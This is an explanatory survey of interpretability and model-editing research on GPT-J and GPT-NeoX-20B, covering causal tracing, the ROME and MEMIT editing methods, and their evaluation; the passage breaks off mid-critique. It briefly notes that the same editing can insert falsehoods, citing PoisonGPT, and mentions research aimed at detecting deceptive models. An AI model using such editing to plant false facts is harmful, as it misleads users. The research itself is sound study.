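# Safety and interpretability research done on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX

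## The two models and what EleutherAI said they would make possible

GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B are large language models, programs that compute how likely each possible next word is, given a piece of text. EleutherAI, a volunteer group organised online, published GPT-J-6B in June 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. Both have open weights, so anyone can download the learned numbers that define the model and run, inspect or alter it on their own machine. Few models of comparable size were open at the time, and EleutherAI gave safety research as a main reason for releasing its own.

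### EleutherAI and the Pile

EleutherAI dates its founding to July 2020, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a server on the chat platform Discord. OpenAI had just described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI did not release the model but sold access through an API, a web service that lets customers send text to the model and receive text back. The founders wanted an open equivalent. Leahy told VentureBeat around the start of 2021 that the project had begun as "something of a joke".

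According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, and the group had no formal membership, so anyone who took part belonged. Its computing power was donated. Google lent its own chips, called TPUs, through a research programme, and the cloud company CoreWeave lent graphics processors. According to EleutherAI's history of its first year, the group would in return thank CoreWeave "very loudly" and publish the weights. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in early 2023 and now has 15 staff.

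OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data either, so the volunteers collected their own. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting dataset, which contains 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources, or roughly 900 billion characters. The largest part is filtered web pages (227 GiB), followed by books copied from a private file-sharing site (101 GiB), program code from GitHub (95 GiB), medical papers from PubMed Central (90 GiB) and scientific preprints (56 GiB). English Wikipedia takes up only 6.4 GiB, and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron take up less than 1 GiB. Gao and colleagues repeated the sources they thought were better, so one full pass over the Pile includes Wikipedia three times and PubMed Central twice, for a total of 1,254 GiB.

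Because the Pile was public, researchers could look up what text a model had been trained on and how often it appeared. The deliberate repetition also matters for any study of what a model memorises.

### The models in figures

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Both of EleutherAI's models are transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and nearly every large language model since. A transformer passes one long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers with the same structure. The length of that list is the model's width. The figures below come from EleutherAI's GPT-J model card, InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J*, and *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), the technical report on the larger model.

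| | GPT-J-6B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6.05 billion | 20 billion |
| Layers | 28 | 44 |
| Width | 4,096 | 6,144 |
| Attention heads per layer | 16 | 64 |
| Training text | 402 billion tokens | about 470 billion tokens |
| Training time | about 5 weeks | about 11 weeks |
| Longest input | 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens |

GPT-J was something of a stopgap. EleutherAI had code for a much larger model but could not get the GPUs to train it because of a worldwide shortage, so it used its spare TPUs to train a medium-sized model, which Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki developed. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, Black and colleagues measured 68% for GPT-J, 72% for GPT-NeoX-20B and 75% for the largest GPT-3 model. GPT-J was about level with the GPT-3 model of its own size.

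EleutherAI also published checkpoints of GPT-NeoX-20B, which are copies of the weights saved every 1,000 steps during its 150,000-step training run. Both models are very small compared with those of 2026. Black and colleagues note that by the spring of 2022, laboratories had already trained models with more than 500 billion parameters, 25 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B.

### One token through a layer

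Take GPT-J and the prompt "The cat sat on the", and follow the last token, "the".

The model looks the token up in a table that holds 4,096 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The token's list of numbers, or vector, is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. Every layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the stream to a shared memory because layers do not overwrite it. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) credits Elhage and colleagues (2021) with popularizing this view.

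Each layer has two parts. One part, the attention heads, moves information between positions. A head computes a short vector, the query, from the stream at "the", and another, the key, from the stream at each position up to and including "the". The better a key matches the query, the larger the share its position gets, and the shares add up to one. The head then copies a mixture of information from those positions, weighted by their shares. Information about "cat" and "sat" can therefore reach the position of "the", a word that is uninformative on its own.

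The MLP layer works on one position at a time and does no copying, as the formula in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) shows. In GPT-J it expands the 4,096 numbers to 16,384, applies a simple non-linear function and compresses the result back to 4,096. The two matrices that do the expanding and compressing hold about 134 million weights in each layer. The 28 MLP layers therefore hold about 3.8 billion of GPT-J's 6 billion weights, which makes them an obvious place to look for stored knowledge.

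In GPT-3 the MLP layer comes after the attention heads and works on what they have just added. EleutherAI ran the two side by side. With $x_{l-1}$ for the stream before layer $l$, and LN for a rescaling step called layer normalisation, one layer of GPT-J computes

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x_{l-1})) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x_{l-1})).$$

The reason for the parallel arrangement was speed, and Black and colleagues report that it increased throughput by 15%. It also means that the output of the attention heads in layer 10 cannot reach an MLP until layer 11, a difference to keep in mind when a study compares GPT-J with a model of the usual design. GPT-NeoX-20B has the same arrangement, except that a coding oversight gave attention and the MLP separate normalisations. The team noticed too late to restart training, but small experiments afterwards showed no difference in performance.

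After the last layer the stream at "the" is simply the sum of everything that went into it, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes out for transformers in general. With $a_l$ and $m_l$ for the attention and MLP outputs of layer $l$,

$$x_{28} = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{28} a_l + \sum_{l=1}^{28} m_l.$$

The model normalises this vector once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns each logit $z_w$ into a probability $p_w = e^{z_w} / \sum_v e^{z_v}$. If the model predicts well, "mat" or "floor" gets one of the highest probabilities.

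The weights are the numbers in the model's tables and matrices, and they stay the same for every prompt. The activations are all the numbers the model computes anew for each prompt, including the stream and the heads' outputs. Someone who sees only the output text doesn't have access to the weights or the activations.

### The promise

Writing for EleutherAI on its blog in 2021, Leahy made the case for release in *Why Release a Large Language Model?* He argued that the first AI able to transform society might be little more than a scaled-up transformer, which would make the models of 2021 early examples of the systems to worry about. GPT-3 already existed and no disaster had followed, so he considered models of its size evidently safe to handle. Researchers therefore had a chance to do the critical work before more dangerous models arrived.

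He argues that this work needs large models that somebody has already trained. Interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) needs "access to the actual underlying model", and some capabilities worth studying appear only at larger scales, such as few-shot learning, in which a model performs better when its prompt includes a few worked examples. He also argues that researchers with little money should be able to take part. But EleutherAI would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters if it had one, because nobody could know what it might do.

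The rest of the post discusses harm. Leahy estimates that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed that a simple method was enough. Well-funded groups were already building their own versions (he lists six, from Microsoft's Turing-NLG to the Chinese Wudao 2.0). He concludes that withholding weights from bad actors was futile, and that companies that kept a model behind a paid API could claim to contribute to safety while giving up almost nothing.

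A weak point in Leahy's reasoning is his claim that if volunteers with donated computers can build such a model, just about anyone can. The donations were enormous. GPT-NeoX-20B took 96 of Nvidia's A100 processors, and Black and colleagues write that training at this scale is often out of reach for small laboratories and independent researchers. A release therefore gives small actors, including malicious ones, a model they could not have built. Leahy would reply that these actors hardly matter, since he expects the most dangerous 1% of actors to do over 99% of the damage, but he offers no data for that figure. Clark (2021), in *The scaling will continue until performance saturates*, an issue of his AI newsletter, did not agree with all of the group's arguments but was glad they were public. He contrasted this with Google, which supplied computing power and gave no public reasons.

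Published research can confirm or refute the claim that open models would make safety research possible. It is much weaker evidence on the claim about harm, because people who misuse a model rarely write papers about it.

Black and colleagues repeated the case a year later in the GPT-NeoX-20B report, adding that seven papers on the limits and ethics of language models already owed their existence to earlier open releases. They were modest about the model itself, which "is not the system we need to align", and offered it as a platform for experiments whose results might carry over. An appendix to the report names five directions for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend:

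- Mechanistic interpretability: working out the procedures by which a model does its tasks, partly in the hope of finding deceptive ones before they cause failures in the world.
- Language models as reward models. In reinforcement learning a system trains against a score that stands in for human judgement, and it tends to exploit the flaws in the score. A model that has learned to predict human writing may have picked up a serviceable picture of human values, and so make a sturdier score.
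- Natural-language transparency: getting a model to write out its steps, or an "internal monologue", so that people can follow them. Black and colleagues warn that the monologue may have nothing to do with how the model arrives at its answer.
- Simulated agents. Given a story about a character who pursues a goal, a model can continue it and so imitate an agent. Are such imitations less prone to seek power than systems built to maximise something?
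- Automated alignment research, from brainstorming to whole papers for humans to review. They concede that this could speed up AI capabilities as well.

Of the five directions, only mechanistic interpretability clearly requires access to the model's internals. Much of the work on monologues, simulated agents and research assistance involves writing prompts and reading the outputs, which a paying OpenAI customer could do with GPT-3, a stronger model. The list alone therefore does not justify open weights, even if all five directions are good ones.

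### Five questions and seven levels of access

To hold the promise against the record, five questions have to be put to each line of research.

Was the work done at all? EleutherAI named topics in advance, and some may have come to nothing.

EleutherAI promised that the models would make this research possible for researchers outside the large laboratories who had few resources. Its loose membership makes it hard to tell whether outsiders did the work, since a university researcher who joined a project on Discord is both an insider and an outsider. The affiliations listed on the papers are the best available guide.

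A study that only asks GPT-J questions and grades its answers benefits from a free model but does not need access to the weights, because an API would have been enough.

It is unclear whether the research needed models this much larger than GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and had been open since 2019. Black and colleagues' own measurements are mixed on whether size is what counts. GPT-J got 24% of two-digit additions right and GPT-NeoX-20B got 57%, which suggests that the ability comes with scale. Yet the GPT-3 version of about GPT-J's size got only 2.5%. Few-shot learning, Leahy's own example, is even harder to explain by size. Five worked examples raised GPT-J's average score by 0.053, but they raised the score of FairSeq, a 13-billion-parameter open model from Meta with different training data, by only 0.018. Black and colleagues suspect that the Pile is the reason. Some of what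 made the two models interesting may thus have come from their training data rather than their size.

Whether a piece of research bears on safety is often a matter of degree. A finding about how a model adds numbers may be good science even if it is unclear whether anyone can use it to make a system safer.

"Needing weights" is too coarse as it stands, because studies differ in what they have to do with a model. Seven levels of access cover them:

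1. Read text. The researcher sends a prompt and reads the continuation. Example: give the model the opening of a document from the Pile and check whether it goes on word for word.
2. Read probabilities. The model's probabilities for possible next tokens are visible, not just the token it picks. Gao and colleagues scored GPT-3 on the Pile this way, through OpenAI's API, by how much probability it gave to each token that really came next. For most of the sources they used a tenth of the test text, to save money.
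3. Read activations. An example is the logit lens, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes: take the residual stream after, say, layer 12, apply the final normalisation and unembedding as if the model ended there, and see which next token it favours so far.
4. Change activations or take gradients. Run GPT-J on "The capital of France is" and save the stream at "France" after layer 5. Then run it on "The capital of Italy is" with the saved vector in place of the one at "Italy". If the answer turns from Rome to Paris, that vector carried the country. (This is activation patching.) A gradient gives related information by calculus: how much a logit would move if an activation moved slightly.
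5. Change weights. The usual form is fine-tuning, which means further training on new text, for instance a few thousand medical questions with answers.
6. Search the training data. Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-J did better on an arithmetic problem the more often its terms occurred in the Pile.
7. Compare checkpoints. Run the same addition test on copies of GPT-NeoX-20B from step 10,000, step 20,000 and so on, and find out when the skill appears.

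OpenAI's customers could already get text and probabilities from its models. To read or change activations, or to change weights at will, a researcher needs the weights or an owner willing to run the experiment. Open weights do not help with searching the training data. Black and colleagues wanted to look for the arithmetic effect in the FairSeq models but could not, because Meta had released the weights without the training text. Checkpoints are available only if the developer kept them and put them online.

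Researchers also need hardware that can run the models. At two bytes per weight, GPT-J takes up 12 GB, and InfoQ reports that Komatsuzaki told users it could run on anything with slightly more memory than that. GPT-NeoX-20B takes up 40 GB, so running it in 2022 required two top-end gaming cards or one professional card, and fine-tuning it required considerably more. Black and colleagues acknowledged that wide access to models would also require wide access to computers, and invited researchers who lacked them to get in touch.

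## Locating and rewriting single facts: ROME and MEMIT

Given the words "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of", a GPT-style model predicts "soccer". The prompt doesn't contain that information, so the model must add it somewhere between the name and the prediction. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where this happens, then used what they found to change single facts without retraining the model. According to their project page, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they wanted to understand large, opaque networks and to fix their mistakes.

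They made the discovery on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and repeated parts of the work on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. A follow-up by largely the same group used only the two EleutherAI models. Both papers represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Megan Rapinoe, plays the sport of, soccer).

### Three runs of one sentence

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that puts the same prompt through the model three times.

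1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual. The researcher saves the residual stream at every token position after every layer, and notes the probability of the right answer, "soccer".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, here "Megan Rapinoe". The model now has little to go on about whom the sentence concerns, and the probability of "soccer" falls.
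3. The restored run uses the same noise, but at one position and one layer the researcher puts back the vector from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point in the normal way.

If "soccer" becomes likely again, the restored vector carried enough information to recover the fact. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, set out the two quantities involved. For the right answer $o$, and a state at position $i$ and layer $l$,

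$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o),$$

$$\text{indirect effect}_{i,l} = P_{\text{restored at } i,l}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o).$$

Measuring the indirect effect at every position and layer shows where the fact passes through the model. The noise has to be strong, because with much weaker noise the corrupted run hardly differed from the clean one, which left little to restore. Meng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors and averaged the results over ten noise samples.

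### Where the effect peaks

The detailed figures come from GPT-2 XL, in which Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.5 percentage points.

Restoring a single state helped most at the end of the prompt in the last layers and at the last token of the subject's name in much earlier layers. The first result is unsurprising because the final vector there determines the prediction, but nobody had reported the second before. The average effect at the last subject token peaks around layer 15 of 48 (counting from 0). Restoring one vector there raises the probability to 15.0%, an indirect effect of 6.5 points, or about a third of the total effect.

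They then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs, to see which part of a layer was responsible for the effect. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had the largest effect when the window was centred on layer 17. The effect of restoring attention outputs was largest at the last word of the prompt, around layer 32. The forum post *But is it really in Rome?* points out that the method can't single out one layer because it uses a ten-layer window.

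The researchers narrowed the range with another experiment, in which they restored a state at the last subject token but kept that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a low-layer state now had little effect, while restoring a high-layer state worked nearly as well as before. The low-layer state therefore needs the MLPs above it to have its effect, and the high-layer state already includes their contribution.

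From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers receive a vector encoding the subject and add the model's stored information about it to the stream. Attention heads in higher layers would then copy the result to the end of the prompt. This describes the average case, and there are exceptions in which the last token of the subject is not the decisive one, such as "Electric" in "Mitsubishi Electric" or "Player" in "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token is "Windows".

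Meng and colleagues also traced GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL and run attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer. They used the same prompts, leaving out those for which the larger models predicted a different word. The maps looked much like those for GPT-2 XL, with effects concentrated at the last subject token and a large role for the MLPs. But attention in the very first layers also had a visible effect at that token, much more so than in GPT-2 XL. The researchers suggested that attention might play a larger part in storing facts in these models, or that a shallower model might have to assemble the subject's name from its tokens within a layer or two.

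A second tracing experiment on GPT-J favours the latter. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) took 501 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly and repeated the freezing test, once for attention and once for the MLPs. Freezing attention at the last subject token did not shift the curve, but freezing the MLPs opened a wide gap, which shrank after layer 8. Meng and colleagues concluded that layers 3 to 8 do most of the retrieval in GPT-J, and they chose layers 6 to 10 for GPT-NeoX-20B. Both papers call these "middle" layers, but they lie in the first third of GPT-J's stack and the first quarter of GPT-NeoX-20B's.

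### Writing a fact into one matrix

If an MLP layer looks up facts, it should be possible to write a new fact into it. Meng and colleagues based Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on this idea.

Of the two matrices in an MLP layer, ROME changes only the compressing one, $W$. It treats the matrix's input $k$ as a key that identifies the subject and the output $v$ as the value stored under that key. Suppose that training has left the layer with many keys, the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values, the columns of $V$. The best $W$ makes $WK$ as close as possible to $V$ in squared error, and the standard solution of that problem satisfies

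$$WKK^T = VK^T.$$

ROME needs a new matrix $W'$ that returns a chosen value $v_*$ for a chosen key $k_*$ and otherwise stays as faithful as possible to the old pairs. This means minimising $\|W'K - V\|^2$ subject to $W'k_* = v_*$. With a vector of multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T.$$

Subtract the previous equation, write $C$ for $KK^T$, and most of the terms cancel:

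$$(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T.$$

The constraint then fixes $\Lambda$. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ has to give $v_*$, hence

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the value the layer should return and the value it returns now. The change is called "rank-one" because each of its rows is a multiple of the same list of numbers.

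A small case shows the effect. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the 2×2 identity matrix, and let $k_* = (1,1)$ and $v_* = (3,1)$. The old matrix returns $(1,1)$ for this key, so the gap is $(2,0)$. The denominator is $1 + 1 = 2$, which makes $\Lambda = (1,0)$, and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

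The new matrix maps $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$, as required. It still maps $(1,-1)$ to itself, because that key is at right angles to $k_*$. The key $(1,0)$ overlaps with $k_*$, so its output changes from $(1,0)$ to $(2,0)$. An edit is therefore most likely to damage subjects whose keys are similar to $k_*$.

The matrix $C$ limits this damage where it would matter most. Suppose the old keys make heavy use of the first coordinate, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The same edit then gives

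$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1.4&1.6\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The target key still returns $(3,1)$, but $(1,0)$ moves only to $(1.4,0)$. The formula shifts most of the change to the coordinate that the old keys rarely use.

Nobody has the list of all keys from training, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 vectors collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. For GPT-J they could have used the Pile, but the method doesn't require the model's own training text.

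To find $k_*$ for the Eiffel Tower, for example, ROME places the name after 20 short random texts, reads the layer's key at the last token of the name each time, and averages the results. To find $v_*$, it replaces the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector and adjusts the vector by gradient descent until the model predicts the new object, such as "Rome" as the tower's city. A penalty keeps the predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still identifies it as a tower. The weights stay fixed until the formula is used to write the pair into $W$.

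The whole edit takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL and about four on GPT-J. It changes one matrix, in layer 18 of GPT-2 XL or layer 5 of GPT-J. In GPT-J that matrix has 67 million weights, about 1% of the model.

After ROME edited GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model continued a sentence about travelling to the tower from Berlin with a train journey to Rome. Given another prompt, it described the tower as standing opposite the Vatican. Neither prompt resembled the sentence used to make the edit.

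### The COUNTERFACT test

One successful edit is weak evidence that an editing method works. The model might learn only to repeat the new sentence, or it might start to say that every monument is in Rome. Meng and colleagues built COUNTERFACT, a set of 21,919 false facts, to measure both failures. They chose false facts because earlier tests had often used answers to which the model already assigned a high probability, which made editing look easier than it was.

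One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Besides the sentence that defines the edit, it includes two rewordings and ten prompts about neighbours, which are other subjects with the same true answer, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. These neighbours were a deliberate choice, since their keys are probably close to the edited one. The main measures are:

- Efficacy: the share of edits after which the model gives the new object (Glasgow) a higher probability than the true one (Ankara), on the prompt used for the edit.
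- Generalisation: the same share on the rewordings.
- Specificity: the share of neighbour prompts on which the true object still has the higher probability.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. A separate fluency score measures the variety of word pairs and triples in text the edited model generates, and it drops when the model repeats itself.

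These measures only compare two candidate words. An edit counts as a success if the model gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara, even if it predicts a third city. The unedited GPT-J ranks the false object higher in 16% of cases and gets the neighbours right in 83%, which is roughly the ceiling for specificity.

The comparison included MEND, an earlier method that doesn't depend on knowing where the model stores a fact. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained small auxiliary networks to turn the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use into a more local edit. Edits are very fast once these networks are trained, but each model needs its own, and training them takes up to a day on one graphics processor.

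The results for GPT-J on 2,000 records, with one edit at a time, were as follows. All figures except fluency are percentages.

| Method | Score | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.6 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 621.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 25.5 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 387.8 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 68.7 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 622.8 |
| MEND | 63.2 | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 620.5 |
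| ROME | 91.5 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 620.1 |

Plain fine-tuning, here meaning further training of one MLP matrix on the new sentence, wrote every fact into GPT-J but badly damaged the model. On nearly 90% of the neighbour prompts, GPT-J now preferred the new, false object. Its prose also broke down. When asked to continue a sentence about the parents of a musician whom the edit had assigned to Frankfurt, it repeated the word "Frankfurt" over and over. On GPT-2 XL, plain fine-tuning still got 40.4% of neighbour prompts right. The failure was much worse on GPT-J, the larger model, but size may not be the reason, because the fine-tuning changed layer 21 in GPT-J and layer 1 in GPT-2 XL.

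Constrained fine-tuning, which keeps every weight within a tiny distance of its old value, is a stronger alternative. It protected the neighbours as well as ROME did, but the new fact prevailed less than half the time when the prompt was reworded. ROME's advantage over the best simple alternative on GPT-J is therefore almost entirely in generalisation.

Meng and colleagues also had 15 volunteers compare texts, though only from GPT-2 XL. The volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than the text from constrained fine-tuning. They also found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, a difference that did not show up in the automatic measure. The GPT-J samples have flaws too. After ROME was used to make the musician a native of Frankfurt, GPT-J's text said that his parents were from Frankfurt but that he "was born and raised in Hanover".

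The edits also work in only one direction. A model can learn that the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle without changing how it completes "The Space Needle is", so correcting both takes two edits.

Meng and colleagues checked the link between tracing and editing by applying ROME to GPT-2 XL at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, where tracing had found the strongest effect. The team took this as confirmation that facts are stored there, a conclusion later researchers disputed.

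### Thousands of edits at once

ROME changes one fact at a time, but a model that is a few years out of date is wrong about thousands. Applying ROME repeatedly doesn't solve this problem. When Meng and colleagues tried it on GPT-J, ROME performed well for about 10 edits but was deteriorating by 32. MEND worked for a single edit, had declined steeply by six, and was completely ineffective by 1,000.

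MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) modifies ROME to calculate all the edits together and spread them over several layers.

Take the joint calculation for one layer first. ROME forces the matrix to return the new value exactly. With thousands of new keys that would require violent changes, so MEMIT minimises the total squared error on the old and new pairs combined. Let $K_1$ hold the new keys, $M_1$ the new values, and $C_0$ the sum $K_0K_0^T$ over the old keys. The solution for the change $\Delta$ in the matrix satisfies

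$$\Delta\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T) = (M_1 - WK_1)K_1^T,$$

and therefore

$$\Delta = (M_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}.$$

In the small example from before, with $C_0$ as the identity, MEMIT's new matrix returns $(2.33, 1)$ for the key $(1,1)$. That is two thirds of the way from the old value $(1,1)$ to the desired $(3,1)$, which ROME reaches exactly.

A constant, $\lambda$, sets the balance between preserving old memories and adding new ones. Meng and colleagues estimated the average of $kk^T$ from Wikipedia text and multiplied it by $\lambda$ to get $C_0$, so $\lambda$ is in effect the number of typical old memories to be preserved. They used 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for GPT-NeoX-20B. Raising $\lambda$ preserved more of the original model but weakened the edits, and the overall score was best at around 10,000.

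Because the residual stream is a sum, six layers can each supply a sixth of a change. For GPT-J the procedure is:

1. For each new fact, find by gradient descent the vector that the stream would need at the last subject token after layer 8 to make the model predict the new object. Call it $z$.
2. At layer 3, compute the gap between $z$ and the current state after layer 8, and use the formula to write one sixth of the gap into that layer's matrix, for all facts at once.
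3. Run the model again, because the change in layer 3 alters the input of every later layer. Write one fifth of the remaining gap into layer 4.
4. Continue with a quarter, a third and a half, until layer 8 takes on whatever is left.

MEMIT spreads its edits across several layers because smaller changes to the weights tend to do less harm. In tests on GPT-J, editing more of the layers improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity. Editing late MLPs, or attention instead of MLPs, gave considerably worse results.

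Meng and colleagues then inserted up to 10,000 false facts from COUNTERFACT in one batch. At the full 10,000 the results were:

| Model and method | Score | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edit | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 23.1 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 |
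| GPT-J, ROME | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, no edit | 23.7 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620.4 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, MEMIT | 82.0 | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 |

Some of these figures are easy to misread. ROME has 50% in all three columns, which is chance level for a measure that compares two words. After ten thousand successive edits, the model could no longer tell the objects apart. MEND's specificity is excellent only because its edits left GPT-J almost unchanged. Fine-tuning has a respectable score but the worst fluency in the table.

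MEMIT was the only method that inserted the facts and left the model working. However, it lowered specificity by about 10 points on GPT-J and 11 on GPT-NeoX-20B, so a model with 10,000 corrected facts would also give some new wrong answers about related subjects that nobody meant to change.

A second test on GPT-J used 10,000 true facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, and was stricter because the right answer had to be the model's top prediction. MEMIT raised accuracy from 26% to 97% on the edited prompts and from 26% to 90% on rewordings. Accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at 27% with MEMIT but fell to 1% with ROME. So the success on COUNTERFACT doesn't depend on the lenient comparison of two words. But the unrelated questions were chosen at random, and Meng and colleagues had already found that such questions are poor at revealing damage, which mostly affects facts about similar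 subjects.

The group also tried two practical cases on GPT-J. After they entered the results of the American elections of November 2022, the model ranked the new fact above the old one on every edited prompt and on 94% of rewordings. Adding the constellations of 289 stars raised its accuracy from 53% to 86%. Some kinds of fact, notably the sport an athlete plays, were harder to edit with every method.

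The results above are for edits made in a single batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's answers about neighbouring facts get steadily worse when MEMIT edits are made one after another.

### Access, and what the larger models added

None of this work could have been done through an API. Causal tracing replaces activations in the middle of a computation, and the search for $v_*$ or $z$ takes gradients through the model. Both require the fourth level of access. The edits change weights, which requires the fifth. Neither ROME nor MEMIT used the training data or the checkpoints. The MEMIT experiments on GPT-J fitted on one 48 GB professional graphics card, while those on GPT-NeoX-20B needed two. Making 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J took seven and a half hours.

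The researchers worked at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion in Israel, outside both the large laboratories and EleutherAI. Their support included an AI alignment grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Their work is a clear case of the outside research on mechanisms that EleutherAI had hoped for. Meng and colleagues hoped that such methods would lead to more transparent ways to "edit, control, and audit models". They also warned that a malicious user could insert falsehoods in the same way, which others later demonstrated with PoisonGPT, a tampered version of GPT-J.

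The case that the research needed models of this size is weaker, because tracing, the ROME formula and the first successful edits all came from GPT-2 XL. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B showed that the pattern also held in models four and thirteen times as large, with a different layer design and different training text. ROME's overall score was slightly higher on GPT-J than on GPT-2 XL (91.5 against 89.2). These results mattered because a method that works only on small models would be of little use for safety.

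MEMIT relied more on the two models, since Meng and colleagues developed and tested it on them and used GPT-NeoX-20B to show that mass edits still work at 20 billion weights. But the method also runs on smaller models. Gupta and colleagues adapted it to common-sense judgements, such as whether a tree can kick a ball, using only GPT-2 XL and a model half its size. Tracing showed no pattern while these models performed poorly on the task, and a clear one appeared only after fine-tuning had made them good at it. This suggests that a larger model can be easier to study in its original state if it can already do the task.

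## Whether edits hold and whether tracing shows where facts are stored

ROME and MEMIT depend on the claims that causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, and therefore where to edit it, and that successful edits there confirm the tracing. Both methods do change what GPT-J predicts, but they may not work for the reason their inventors gave, and a model that produces the intended word after an edit may not have absorbed the fact behind it. Researchers have tested both points, often on GPT-J, and most of the results count against the original account.

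### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Meng and colleagues had compared only the average results of tracing and editing, which can agree even if the two are unrelated for individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore compared them one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took a tenth of the COUNTERFACT dataset and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, since tracing can't locate a fact that the model hasn't stored.

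The traces varied widely from fact to fact. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J and MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9, counting from 1 as Hase and colleagues do (Meng and colleagues count from 0 and call them layers 5 and 3 to 8). Many facts had their strongest effect in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, ROME should do well at layer 6 on facts that peak there and worse on facts that peak at layer 18.

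To test this, the researchers needed two numbers for each fact and layer. For tracing, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers, took the largest indirect effect across token positions, and divided it by the total effect. This ratio, which they call the tracing effect, is the share of the lost probability that the restoration recovers.

For editing, they measured how far the edit raised the probability of the new, false answer $o^*$, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

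$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*) - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}.$$

An edit that lifts "Glasgow" from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.49/0.98, or 0.5. This is stricter than COUNTERFACT's efficacy measure.

At layer 6, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers.

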